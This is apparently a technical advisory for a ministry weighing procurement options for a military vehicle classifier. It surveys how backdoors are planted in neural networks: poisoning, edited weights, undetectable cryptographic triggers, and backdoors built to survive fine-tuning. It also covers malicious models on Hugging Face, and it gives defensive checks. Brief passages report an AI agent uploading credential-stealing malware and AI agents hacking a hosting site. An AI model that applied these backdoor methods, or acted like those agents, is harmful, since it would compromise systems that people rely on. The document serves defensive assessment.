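Even if the trigger appeared in a test image, one extra error would barely change the measured accuracy, and a reviewer would have no particular reason to suspect the marking on the vehicle rather than shadow, distance or a poor camera angle.

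The ministry can improve its chances of finding a backdoor by staging images of vehicles with unusual paint, panels or objects on them. This is worth doing for triggers that an enemy could easily use in the field. But the contractor has chosen one trigger from an enormous number of possible colours, shapes and positions, and the ministry can stage only a few.

### Backdoors written directly into the weights

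All the backdoors in the BadNets experiments came from poisoned training data. A supplier who delivers the weights can instead add a backdoor by editing them after training. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) showed that this is practical.

They exploited the fact that a trained network usually contains many artificial neurons that contribute little to its answers. They changed the weights around some of these neurons so that the neurons responded strongly to the trigger, then strengthened their connection to the label the attacker wanted. On ordinary images the altered neurons stayed mostly inactive, and the rest of the network worked as before.

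The researchers tested the method on four collections of small images, showing digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces, with four network designs. The attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points at most. The attack took a few minutes for the simpler networks and about an hour for the most complex one. It required between 50 and 250 sample images and no access to the original training data. With 50 samples of everyday objects, it succeeded 100% of the time, whereas an attacker using poisoned data needed at least 1,000 samples to do about as well.

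These success rates exclude some combinations of trigger and network that were incompatible or on which neither editing nor poisoning worked. For the more complex networks, the researchers also had to adjust the trigger to suit the network, which limits an attacker's choice of trigger. They did not test aerial images or a modern object detector. The experiments show that a supplier can hide a backdoor without poisoned data, but the ministry cannot apply their success rates to its own classifier.

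Several checks that are useful against poisoning do not detect direct editing. The ministry could inspect every training image, relabel a large sample and find nothing, because the data would be clean. An accurate training log would not show the edit either, because the editing happens after the run. The ministry could still detect the change by repeating the last part of the training, which it could do under Offer B.

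Hong and colleagues compare the buyer to a company that orders a program and receives only the compiled file of machine instructions. Scanners can recognise known malicious code in such a file, but no automatic tool reliably finds every new backdoor. The researchers expect the same of neural networks. They think that for any particular backdoor, some test could reveal it, but that no single test will reveal all backdoors, because a supplier who knows the test can edit the weights to pass it. Their edited networks got past several detection methods, most of which were designed on the assumption that the attacker had used poisoned data.

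### Backdoors in the network's structure

A contractor can also change the network's design. Gu and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which one network labels the image as usual and a small second network detects only the trigger. A final layer combines their outputs and returns the attacker's label whenever the second network detects the trigger. They did not test this version because they assumed the buyer had specified the design and would reject a different one.

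Offer A may let the contractor choose the design, which would remove that protection unless the ministry restores it. If the ministry asks for a standard published design and receives the weights, an engineer can compare the delivered model with the published design layer by layer and should be able to see an extra branch. This is much easier than judging millions of weights. A contractor with a good reason to use a new design would have to explain what each part does, and a harmful part could still have a plausible explanation. If the contractor supplies a sealed model that returns only labels, the ministry can't make the comparison.

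### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

The experiments do not show whether better detection methods might eventually solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no such method will detect some backdoors, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret, called a backdoor key, that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The necessary change can depend on the application, unlike a sticker that always looks the same.

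Write $h$ for an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde{h}$ for one with a backdoor. Let $A$ be any test that a buyer could run in a reasonable time, with the result 1 if the buyer judges the classifier suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

$$\left| \Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] \right|$$

is negligible. That means it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the size of the problem $n$ grows. A "reasonable time" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A buyer running such a test would flag a classifier with a backdoor almost exactly as often as an honest one.

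Goldwasser and colleagues proved three results of this kind:

| Classifiers covered | What the buyer can examine | What must be true for the proof to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Its outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Everything, including weights and training data | At least one of two general lattice problems is hard for quantum computers |
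| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU features | Everything, including weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |

#### A buyer who can only query the model

The first result relies on digital signatures. The supplier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. A checking procedure runs beside the ordinary classifier. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every input, the ordinary label goes through. If it is valid, the supplier's label replaces it:

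$$\tilde{h}(m, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the supplier's label} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } m \\ h(m, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the message part of the input and $\sigma$ is the signature part. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. A buyer who found even one input on which the two classifiers differ would have forged a signature.

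If a random input has a one in $2^{128}$ chance of containing a valid signature, a ministry that tested a billion images a second for a century would have a chance of about one in $10^{20}$ of finding one. Enlarging the acceptance test is therefore useless against such a backdoor.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on this assumption, and a supplier could use almost any secure signature scheme. Seeing several of the altered inputs would not help anyone make new ones, so the supplier could sell them one at a time.

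A buyer with white-box access is safer, but still at risk. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the checking procedure, so an engineer who inspects the network might see that it contains something unrelated to recognising vehicles, but still could not find an input that activates it. The researchers also showed that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so a supplier could place one inside a larger classifier without making it deeper. They thought it plausible that a supplier could hide the check better, but did not prove it.

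#### A buyer who can inspect everything

The other two results cover a buyer who has the weights, the design and the training data. They apply to a narrower group of classifiers. In a method called random Fourier features, developers draw the first layer's weights at random and leave them fixed, and training sets only the second layer. For two categories, the classifier is

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x \rangle + b_i)\big) \right)$$

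where $x$ is the input, $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the random numbers, $w_i$ are the trained weights and $\langle g_i, x \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The sign of the total decides the category.

The supplier follows this method exactly and uses the buyer's own data, but tampers with the random numbers. They look random, yet they contain a faint regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since

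$$\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$$

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the total. The classifier gives the opposite label.

A buyer could detect the backdoor only by telling the tampered numbers from truly random ones. This is a version of learning with errors, a well-studied problem. Earlier researchers had proved that solving it efficiently would also solve hard problems about lattices. The third result uses networks with a different simple function, ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a few variables that together make random-looking data vary unusually in one direction. Researchers have linked sparse PCA to planted clique, the problem of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

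In the backdoor based on cosines, the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains one altered image and its original can learn the key by subtracting the original from the altered image.

Modern vehicle classifiers have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting numbers would survive such training. The proofs therefore do not show that a supplier can hide a backdoor in a modern classifier from a buyer who holds the weights, but they do rule out any general method that would clear every kind of classifier.

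The theorems also assume that the attacker can set the values in an input precisely. Someone able to edit the digital footage could do this, but someone painting the roof of a lorry cannot control each pixel in a drone's image, because distance, light and the camera all alter it. The researchers note that a supplier could add error correction to the signature so that it tolerates some disturbance.

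#### Random numbers, robustness tests and fine-tuning

A proof that the supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not expose the cosine backdoor, because the supplier did run that program on that data. The buyer must also control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply them, that the supplier prove they were drawn fairly, or that several independent servers generate them together. The ministry can easily supply them under Offer B, since it writes the training program and can choose the seed, the number from which the program generates all its random values. The researchers warn that arrangements like Offer A, in which the supplier also provides the expertise, are considerably harder to secure.

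Tests for robustness to adversarial examples do not rule out a backdoor either. Suppose a training method reliably produced classifiers that small input changes could not fool. If a supplier could plant an undetectable backdoor in those classifiers, the buyer could not tell a robust classifier from one in which some small change to any input would flip its label.

Further training by the buyer might not remove a backdoor. The researchers proved that a supplier can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives identical outputs and is unchanged by ordinary training steps. A ministry that tried to fine-tune such a network would have reason for suspicion when it saw that none of the weights had changed. But most natural versions of the signature backdoor also survive further training.

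One defence has been proven to work without detecting the backdoor. The buyer adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's outputs. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, the average changes little. More noise protects against larger changes but reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a supplier who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger change. A panel painted on a vehicle would probably be too large a change for this guarantee to cover.

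### The lattice results of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic published new results on lattice problems, which raises the question of whether the proof for cosine networks still holds. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Two standard problems are estimating the distance between the grid's closest points and finding a set of short steps between points, one in each independent direction. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these problems cannot be solved, even approximately, by a quantum computer in polynomial time for lattices in general.

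The new attack concerns structured lattices, a more specialised kind. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that these have extra algebraic regularity that generic lattices lack, which makes encryption more efficient. The main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity when the structured parts are extremely large.

According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks on the mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. Other findings in the collection strengthened the theory behind those systems. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) likewise describes the generic problems as "apparently still standing".

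The assumption behind the cosine backdoor is about generic lattices, so the November results do not contradict it. Even a similar algorithm for generic lattices would not strictly contradict it, because the new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which eventually grows faster than any polynomial. It takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps for the cases it handles best. But a similar algorithm for generic lattices would make cryptographers much less confident in the assumption.

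A real breakthrough against generic lattices might help the ministry in one respect, by allowing a buyer to detect the cosine backdoor. The result for buyers who can only query the model would still hold, because its proof needs only some one-way function, and a supplier could use a signature scheme not based on lattices. The November findings do not address sparse PCA or planted clique, which are different problems.

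### Reconstructing a backdoor planted through labels

An attacker who can only poison training labels is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot create a trigger rule that is easy to install but infeasible for a defender to work out.

Write $V(x) = 1$ if input $x$ contains the trigger and $V(x) = 0$ if it does not. The attacker prepares a set $S$ of examples, labels them according to $V$, and trains a model on them. The attack works if the finished model gives the attacker's output on new inputs for which $V(x) = 1$ and behaves normally on the rest. In that case, anyone can find out what $V$ says about an input by running the model and seeing whether the backdoor activates. Kaneko writes this as

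$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

where $B$ is 1 if the backdoor activates and 0 if it does not. The training procedure has therefore learned the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with a fresh set of equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

If the attacker's model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of inputs with the trigger and activates wrongly on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, the reconstructed rule's error rate is also at most the larger of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$. An attacker can try to prevent reconstruction by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as one based on a cryptographic secret, but the backdoor then fails because the attacker's own training cannot learn the rule either.

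Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 and 9 billion weights. In the first experiment, each input was a sequence of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and half of all possible sequences counted as triggers. Under the easier rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%.

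The harder rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and kept only the remainder after division by 1,024. Both sides scored around 50%, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples, scoring 82% to 87% on them, but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones. Both rules depended on a secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the attacker.

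In another experiment, the backdoor activated only if a text contained all of the chosen strings, which numbered up to ten. As the number of strings grew, the attacker and the defender both needed more examples, and the numbers they needed stayed close. Kaneko then replaced the defender's correct labels with labels obtained by running the suspect model on inputs proposed by an existing search tool. These labels worked as well as the correct ones for one or two strings, but the defender needed more examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

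The last experiment used three published attacks that hide the trigger in a text's grammar, style or choice of words. The attackers' accuracies were 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's were 84%, 80% and 88%.

None of these experiments involved images. The proof does not depend on the kind of network, so it also applies to a vehicle classifier, but the number of examples needed could be very different.

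#### How many trigger examples the ministry would need

The proof assumes that the defender has a set of labelled inputs containing the trigger, which the ministry lacks before it fields the classifier. The set must also be representative of the inputs on which the backdoor activates. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from discovering that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about discovery. In practice, defenders would get examples from staged attacks or from investigating an incident.

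Suppose a labeller poisoned 100 images and the ministry later discovers that its classifier repeatedly mislabelled a convoy. The ministry could collect dozens of frames from that flight, but they might show the same four lorries from nearly the same angle, which would make them a poor substitute for 100 varied examples. Investigators might still guess a simple trigger, such as a coloured panel, from far fewer than 100 examples, because they can use knowledge of vehicles and camouflage that the proof does not take into account.

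#### Suppliers who write the weights

Kaneko's argument works only if the labels are the model's sole source of information about the trigger rule. The starting weights, random numbers, network design and training settings must all be independent of the rule. A supplier who controls the whole training process can violate any of these conditions.

Such a supplier can write a signature check into the network without training the network to perform it. The defender then has no training procedure to repeat, and a set of valid signatures would not help the defender forge another. Kaneko's result therefore does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose backdoors enter through direct changes to the model or through tampered random numbers. Kaneko also excludes poisoned inputs that an attacker has shaped around a secret key, and models that consult an outside service to check for a trigger.

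The two bodies of theory therefore apply to different people under Offer A. Kaneko's proof covers a dishonest employee of a labelling subcontractor who can change only labels, but not the contractor's own engineers or an intruder who reaches the finished weights. If the ministry cannot tell which of them might have tampered with the model, it has to plan for someone who could edit the weights.

### Repeating the contractor's training

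The ministry can rule out some of these attacks by obtaining the contractor's training data and program, running the training on its own secure machine, and fielding the resulting weights. It should choose the random seed itself, after the contractor has handed over everything else. Any changes the contractor made by hand to its finished weights or its random numbers would then have no effect on the fielded model.

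The ministry would still have to review the program for hidden steps and the network's design for unexplained parts. It should also start from random weights, because a pretrained model supplied by the contractor could contain a backdoor. Poisoned images and labels would remain a danger. But an attacker who controlled only the labels could no longer rely on a cryptographic trigger, and the ministry might be able to reconstruct the rule if the backdoor were used.

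Repeating the training takes computing time and staff who can run and review someone else's program. The contractor may also refuse to share the data and the program, since they are probably the most valuable things it owns. With the weights alone, the ministry can compare the network's design with a published one and scan the weights for signs of a backdoor. If the ministry receives only a sealed model, it can do little more than test the outputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a buyer limited to such tests.

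## Assessing a public pretrained model before building on it

Under Offer C, the ministry fine-tunes a public model with its own footage on its own computers, so an outsider's best chance to plant a backdoor is before the ministry downloads the model. Whether the backdoor still works in the finished classifier depends on how much of the model the ministry retrains and how the attacker built the backdoor.

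### How fine-tuning reuses a pretrained model

The early layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into shapes, and the last few layers turn the shapes into a label. Edges and simple shapes look much the same in holiday photographs and drone footage, so a developer can keep the early layers and train the rest with far fewer images than a new network would need.

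Engineers call the reusable part an encoder. It turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $g(x)$. A smaller part, the head $h$, turns that list into a probability for each category:

$$F(x) = h(g(x))$$

Fine-tuning usually takes three steps:

1. The ministry removes the old head, which has outputs for categories it does not need, such as dog breeds.
2. It attaches a new head with random weights and one output for each of its vehicle categories.
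3. It trains the model on its own labelled images. It can freeze the encoder, so that only the head changes, or let training adjust some or all of the encoder's layers as well.

Suppose that the ministry freezes the encoder, and that an attacker has altered it to give any image with the trigger almost the same feature vector as a civilian lorry. Write $x'$ for an image with the trigger and $r$ for an ordinary picture of a lorry. Then

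$$g(x') \approx g(r) \quad \Rightarrow \quad h(g(x')) \approx h(g(r))$$

The head receives only the feature vector, so it gives both images nearly the same probabilities. If the ministry trains the head well enough to recognise lorries, the head will also label images with the trigger as lorries.

Training the encoder as well makes the attacker's job harder but does not necessarily remove the backdoor. None of the ministry's images contains the trigger, so disabling the backdoor does not reduce the loss. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, training does not correct it at all, because small changes to its weights would not affect the loss. However, many backdoors share weights with ordinary features, so training can disrupt these backdoors by accident.

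### From US to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues tested this with a version of their US traffic sign detector trained to make errors whenever the trigger was present. They adapted it to Swedish signs as an unsuspecting user might, increasing the number of categories from three to five, keeping the early layers, and retraining the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

| Swedish detector | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
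|---|---|---|
| Built on an honest US detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on the backdoored US detector | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, backdoor strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| The same, backdoor strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived but was much weaker than on US signs, where the trigger had cut accuracy to 1.3%. The neurons that had responded only to the trigger in the US detector still did so in the Swedish one, so Gu and colleagues tried strengthening the connections into those neurons before the transfer. This made the trigger more damaging but also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs. A user who knew what accuracy to expect might notice that drop.

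### Backdoors in general-purpose encoders

Later attackers in the research literature aimed at the feature vector directly. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes an attack on a category that the public model does not have. The attacker altered a model for German traffic signs, and the user adapted it to US signs by retraining the last two of its eight layers. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with 50 pictures of the chosen US sign, and 70% of the time on average with a single picture. The user's model was 85.6% accurate on clean images, compared with 84.7% for a model built on an unaltered original.

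Checking each of the public model's labels for a backdoor would miss this one, because the target label does not exist until the user adds it. The attack works only if the user leaves the altered layers frozen. The attacker can encourage this by recommending in the model's documentation which layers to freeze, as honest publishers often do.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, attacked general-purpose encoders, which learn from huge collections of images without category labels. Their attacker starts with a clean encoder and one reference picture of the target category, such as a truck found on the internet. The attacker then retrains the encoder to meet three conditions:

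- Images with the trigger get nearly the same feature vector as the reference picture.
- The reference picture keeps roughly its original feature vector.
- Ordinary images also keep roughly their original feature vectors.

The last condition keeps the encoder useful for every other task. The researchers tried the attack on an encoder released by Google and on CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. They then froze each encoder and trained new heads for three tasks.

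| Encoder | Task | Clean accuracy, honest encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | German traffic signs | 76.5% | 78.4% | 98.9% |
| Google | Everyday objects | 95.7% | 95.7% | 99.99% |
| Google | House numbers | 72.6% | 73.8% | 99.9% |
| CLIP | German traffic signs | 82.4% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| CLIP | Everyday objects | 97.1% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
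| CLIP | House numbers | 70.6% | 70.3% | 99.99% |

The attacker did not need the encoder's original training data. For CLIP, the researchers used a small public image collection instead. In another test, they planted backdoors for three tasks at once in a smaller encoder, and each succeeded at least 93% of the time. One poisoned encoder could therefore affect several of the ministry's projects.

The attack depends on the finished classifier labelling the reference picture correctly. Jia and colleagues tried three truck pictures. One gave a success rate of 99.7%, but the other two gave only 11.6% and 0.2% because the classifier mislabelled them. Using all three together restored the rate to 99.2%. In the tests on Google's encoder and CLIP, the trigger was a conspicuous white square covering about 5% of the image. The researchers kept the encoder frozen throughout, so their results do not show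 what happens when a user retrains all of it.

### Backdoors that activate after fine-tuning

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) studied the case where users retrain every layer on clean data. They first tested four earlier attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image network, using aerial and satellite scenes in 45 categories. After this full fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded only 2% to 22% of the time.

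An attacker can prepare for the victim's fine-tuning before releasing a public model. The attacker collects public images resembling those the victim will probably use, fine-tunes several copies of the model on them, and looks for a trigger that works on all the copies. The attacker then trains the encoder to both do its expected task and respond to the trigger, and uses a final round of training to suppress that response.

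In the released encoder, the trigger produced the attacker's label, "parking lot", on 0.01% of images. After the victim fine-tuned every layer on clean images, the trigger produced that label on 87%, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 92.9%. Someone who tested only the downloaded model would have seen almost no effect, even with the correct trigger.

In a harder test, the attacker prepared the backdoor with one collection of aerial scenes and the victim fine-tuned on a different one. The stricter success rate in the table excludes images of real parking lots and counts only images whose label changed to "parking lot" when the researchers added the trigger.

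| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Stricter success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| CLIP | 92.3% | 61.0% | 48.9% |
| DINOv2 | 91.3% | 55.8% | 39.7% |

This is the closest published experiment to Offer C, but its models labelled whole scenes and did not locate vehicles. Its trigger was a faint pattern across the entire image, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which suits someone able to edit digital footage better than someone painting a lorry. The trigger also worked reliably only under mild disturbance. Random noise that reduced clean accuracy from 90% to 74% reduced the attack success rate from 94% to 36%.

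The attacker must also guess the victim's task and categories. When an attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the stricter success rate fell from 45% to 0.04%, although both tasks used the same ten labels. Guessing may be easy in the ministry's case, since any armed force with drones has an obvious use for a vehicle classifier and public aerial images are plentiful. Jin and colleagues do not establish why fine-tuning restores the suppressed behaviour, so it is hard to say which training settings would prevent it.

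### What raises or lowers survival

#### The layers retrained

Retraining more layers generally helps remove a backdoor. The 2019 attack on traffic signs relied on frozen layers, and Jin and colleagues report that its success rate fell from 99% to zero when users retrained every layer. *Active Poisoning* (2024), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, notes that earlier image backdoors could survive when only the last layer was retrained but almost disappeared when the whole model was.

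To save memory, many developers now add a small set of adjustable weights to a model and leave the original ones unchanged. Jin and colleagues tried one such method, LoRA, on images of house numbers. It adjusted 2.5% of the weights, and their attack still succeeded 55% of the time, about as often as after full retraining. This was a single run, so it is weak evidence about LoRA in general.

#### The kind of backdoor

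Simple backdoors often fade quickly when a model is fine-tuned on clean data. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) trained three kinds of network on poisoned pictures, then fine-tuned them on a smaller clean set. For ResNet-50 on flower pictures, the success rate of a black-square trigger fell from 75% to 8%. For NasNet, it fell from 65% to 18%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. Some stronger patterns covering the whole image survived the fine-tuning.

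An attacker who plans for fine-tuning can make a backdoor more likely to survive it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attack on models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions. The attacker finds the parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes and puts the backdoor only there. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor worked 95% of the time in one simulated environment and 80% of the time on real robot tasks, compared with 32% and 37% for an earlier attack.

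A backdoor in the network's design can survive fine-tuning unchanged. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) compared two backdoors in a small model that detects people in camera images. One added a branch to the calculation, and the other came from poisoned training data. After fine-tuning on clean images, the added branch still worked 100% of the time, while the poisoned version's success rate fell from 74% to 36%. The original model, with no backdoor, missed people in images with the trigger at the same 36% rate, so fine-tuning had removed all measurable effect of the poisoning. Ring and Divyanshu work for HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner for such branches, but the design comparison recommended for Offer A would also reveal them.

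#### The amount of clean data and training

*Context is the Key* (2024) reports tests on large vision models that carry out tasks such as removing rain from pictures. Users fine-tuned the models with 1%, 10% or 100% of the available data. The backdoors weakened more as the amount of data grew, and they disappeared on simpler tasks.

More data does not always have this effect. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, the victim had about 600,000 clean images, some 200 times as many as the attacker had used, and the attack still succeeded 55% of the time. The ratio hardly mattered, since the attack succeeded 52% of the time when the attacker used 73,000 images.

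The content of the clean data mattered more. The attack's success rate fell to zero when the victim's data included a correctly labelled, trigger-free copy of every image the attacker had poisoned. With copies of three quarters of those images, the rate was 7%, but with a quarter or half it varied widely from run to run. The ministry will not know which images an attacker used. It could add correctly labelled public aerial images in the hope of including some of them, but that would bring back the risk of poisoned public data.

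The length of training and the size of each step limit how far the weights can move. Write $\theta_0$ for the downloaded weights, $\theta_T$ for the weights after $T$ training steps, $\eta$ for the step size, and $\gamma$ for the steepness of the loss at the start. For short runs with small steps, Jin and colleagues derive the approximate limit

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \lesssim \gamma \eta T$$

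Training for ten times as many steps allows the weights to move up to ten times as far. The formula gives only an upper limit, and the weights may move in directions that leave the backdoor intact. Larger steps can also destroy the useful features the ministry chose the model for.

#### Later fine-tuning

A backdoor that appears to be gone can return. In one fine-tuned model, Jin and colleagues removed neurons that were inactive on clean images. The attack success rate fell to 20%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from about 92% to 62%. When they fine-tuned the model again to recover its accuracy, the attack success rate rose to 48%. So if the ministry retrains its classifier each year on new footage, it cannot rely on a backdoor test from the first year.

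Backdoors in language models can also partly survive fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that made a model reveal its hidden instructions still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The model's accuracy on that task was within 0.2 points of that of a model without the backdoor.

Full retraining with plenty of varied data is therefore a sensible default for Offer C. It removes many simple backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but it is not evidence that a downloaded encoder was clean. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists backdoors inherited from pretrained encoders among the cases where many standard defences struggle. It recommends checking both a model's origin and its weights.

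### Dangers on model-sharing sites

A downloaded model can harm the ministry in three ways. Malicious code may run when someone loads the files, a familiar name may belong to an imitation or a tampered copy, and an otherwise genuine model may have a backdoor in its weights. A defense against one of these may not protect against the others.

| Danger | What a safe weight format does | What a file scanner does |
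|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | Blocks code in the weights file, but not in other files | Finds much known malicious code, but can miss new or compressed code |
| Imitation or tampered copy | Nothing | Finds it only if the files contain something suspicious |
| Backdoor in the weights | Nothing | Nothing, unless it also analyses the weights or the model's behaviour |

#### Malicious code

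Developers long shared many models in Pickle, a Python format that can contain both data and instructions that run when the file is loaded. The newer Safetensors format stores only arrays of numbers and short descriptions of them. Its loader also rejects a file if the arrays do not fill it exactly, according to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. This prevents an attacker from appending a program.

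Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious language models in the GGUF format. The site had counted 2,428 downloads, possibly by fewer people. One attacker had hidden a remote-control program for Windows in two of the models, after the last array of weights, where programs that run GGUF models ignore any data. The attacker later changed the template that prepares each conversation so that the models' replies included a request to run a command that unpacked the program. Anyone who inspected the template before this change would have found nothing wrong. Antivirus programs also missed the program in its compressed form.

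These were language models, and a vehicle classifier has no conversation template. But the attacker's method of publishing a harmless version and changing it later would work for any model the ministry updates automatically.

A downloaded model can include malicious code even if its weights file is safe. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the security company JFrog discovered that an AI agent had uploaded a fake version of Llama, a public language model, with code to steal passwords and keys. The model's settings file pointed to that code, which ran before any weights loaded if the user had allowed the repository to run its own programs. A second upload contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

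#### Imitations and tampered copies

The fake Llama also relied on a familiar name, as did other attacks that year. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Qwen2, another public language model, was imitated on a mass scale. Trying to run an imitation started a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular imitations contained no neural network, so popularity is poor evidence that a model is genuine.

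In May 2026, HiddenLayer disclosed a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter that posed as an OpenAI project, according to 新浪网's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026). It contained a trojan in the older sense, a malicious program in disguise.

These imitations would probably fail as soon as someone tried to use them for real work. A more careful attacker could copy a genuine encoder, add a backdoor and republish it under a similar name. Jia and colleagues considered this attacker and found that the copy could perform as well as the original.

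An attacker might also replace a model file and keep its original name. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained models, where anyone could edit the page that listed them. They found 22 entries with no hash. One well-known model did not match its published hash, probably because its publisher had forgotten to update the hash. None of the 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch.

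Hosting sites have also had security failures. Besides the weaknesses Wiz found at Hugging Face, Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents hacked the site earlier in 2026. A break-in is a reason to get a model's hash or signature from its publisher and not only from the host, even though it does not mean that the intruder altered any models.

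#### Backdoors in the weights

The attacks above used ordinary malicious programs. As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden trigger in real-world use, so the evidence for the danger of such triggers comes from experiments. Converting a model from Pickle to Safetensors removes executable code but copies every weight, including any that carry a backdoor.

Some formats, such as ONNX, store the network's design together with the weights. Loading an ONNX file does not require the publisher's Python code, which removes one danger. But the branch that Ring and Divyanshu added still worked every time after conversion to ONNX and to TensorRT, another widely used format.

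### Checks for Offer C

Before downloading a model, the ministry should:

- Train a network from random weights on its own 50,000 images and measure its accuracy. If a pretrained model would add little, the ministry can avoid this route of attack.
- Find the repository through the publisher's own website, and compare the account name letter by letter.
- Prefer a model with a standard published design, weights in Safetensors and a documented training history.
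- Choose one exact version, and get its hash or signature from the publisher.
- Record in the bill of materials any earlier models from which this one derives, since each could have introduced a backdoor.

After downloading it, the ministry should:

- Open the files on an isolated machine that has no network connection and holds no passwords or operational data.
- Check the hash or signature, then scan every file, including settings and scripts.
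- Refuse to run code from the repository. Staff should load the weights into the ministry's own copy of the published design and investigate any layer that does not fit.
- Store the approved copy internally, turn off automatic updates, and assess any new version from the beginning.

During and after fine-tuning, the ministry should:

- Decide for itself which layers to train, without relying on the publisher's advice. It should retrain the whole encoder unless this clearly harms accuracy.
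- Build a second classifier in the same way from an unrelated publisher's encoder, and have analysts review images on which the two disagree. This can reveal errors specific to one encoder, though a rare trigger may still not appear in the test images.
- Run its backdoor tests on the finished classifier as well as on the download, because a backdoor can be inactive until fine-tuning.
- Repeat those tests whenever it retrains the classifier, even if all the new footage is its own.

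## Checking whether a trigger would work on military sensors

A backdoor in the ministry's classifier can do harm only if its trigger reaches the classifier in a recognisable form. Someone with access to the drone's video feed could insert the trigger into the images digitally, but could also erase the vehicles and would hardly need a backdoor. An enemy without such access has to put a real marking or object in front of the camera. They can do this easily enough on their own vehicles, but they cannot choose the drone's distance, viewing angle or the light.

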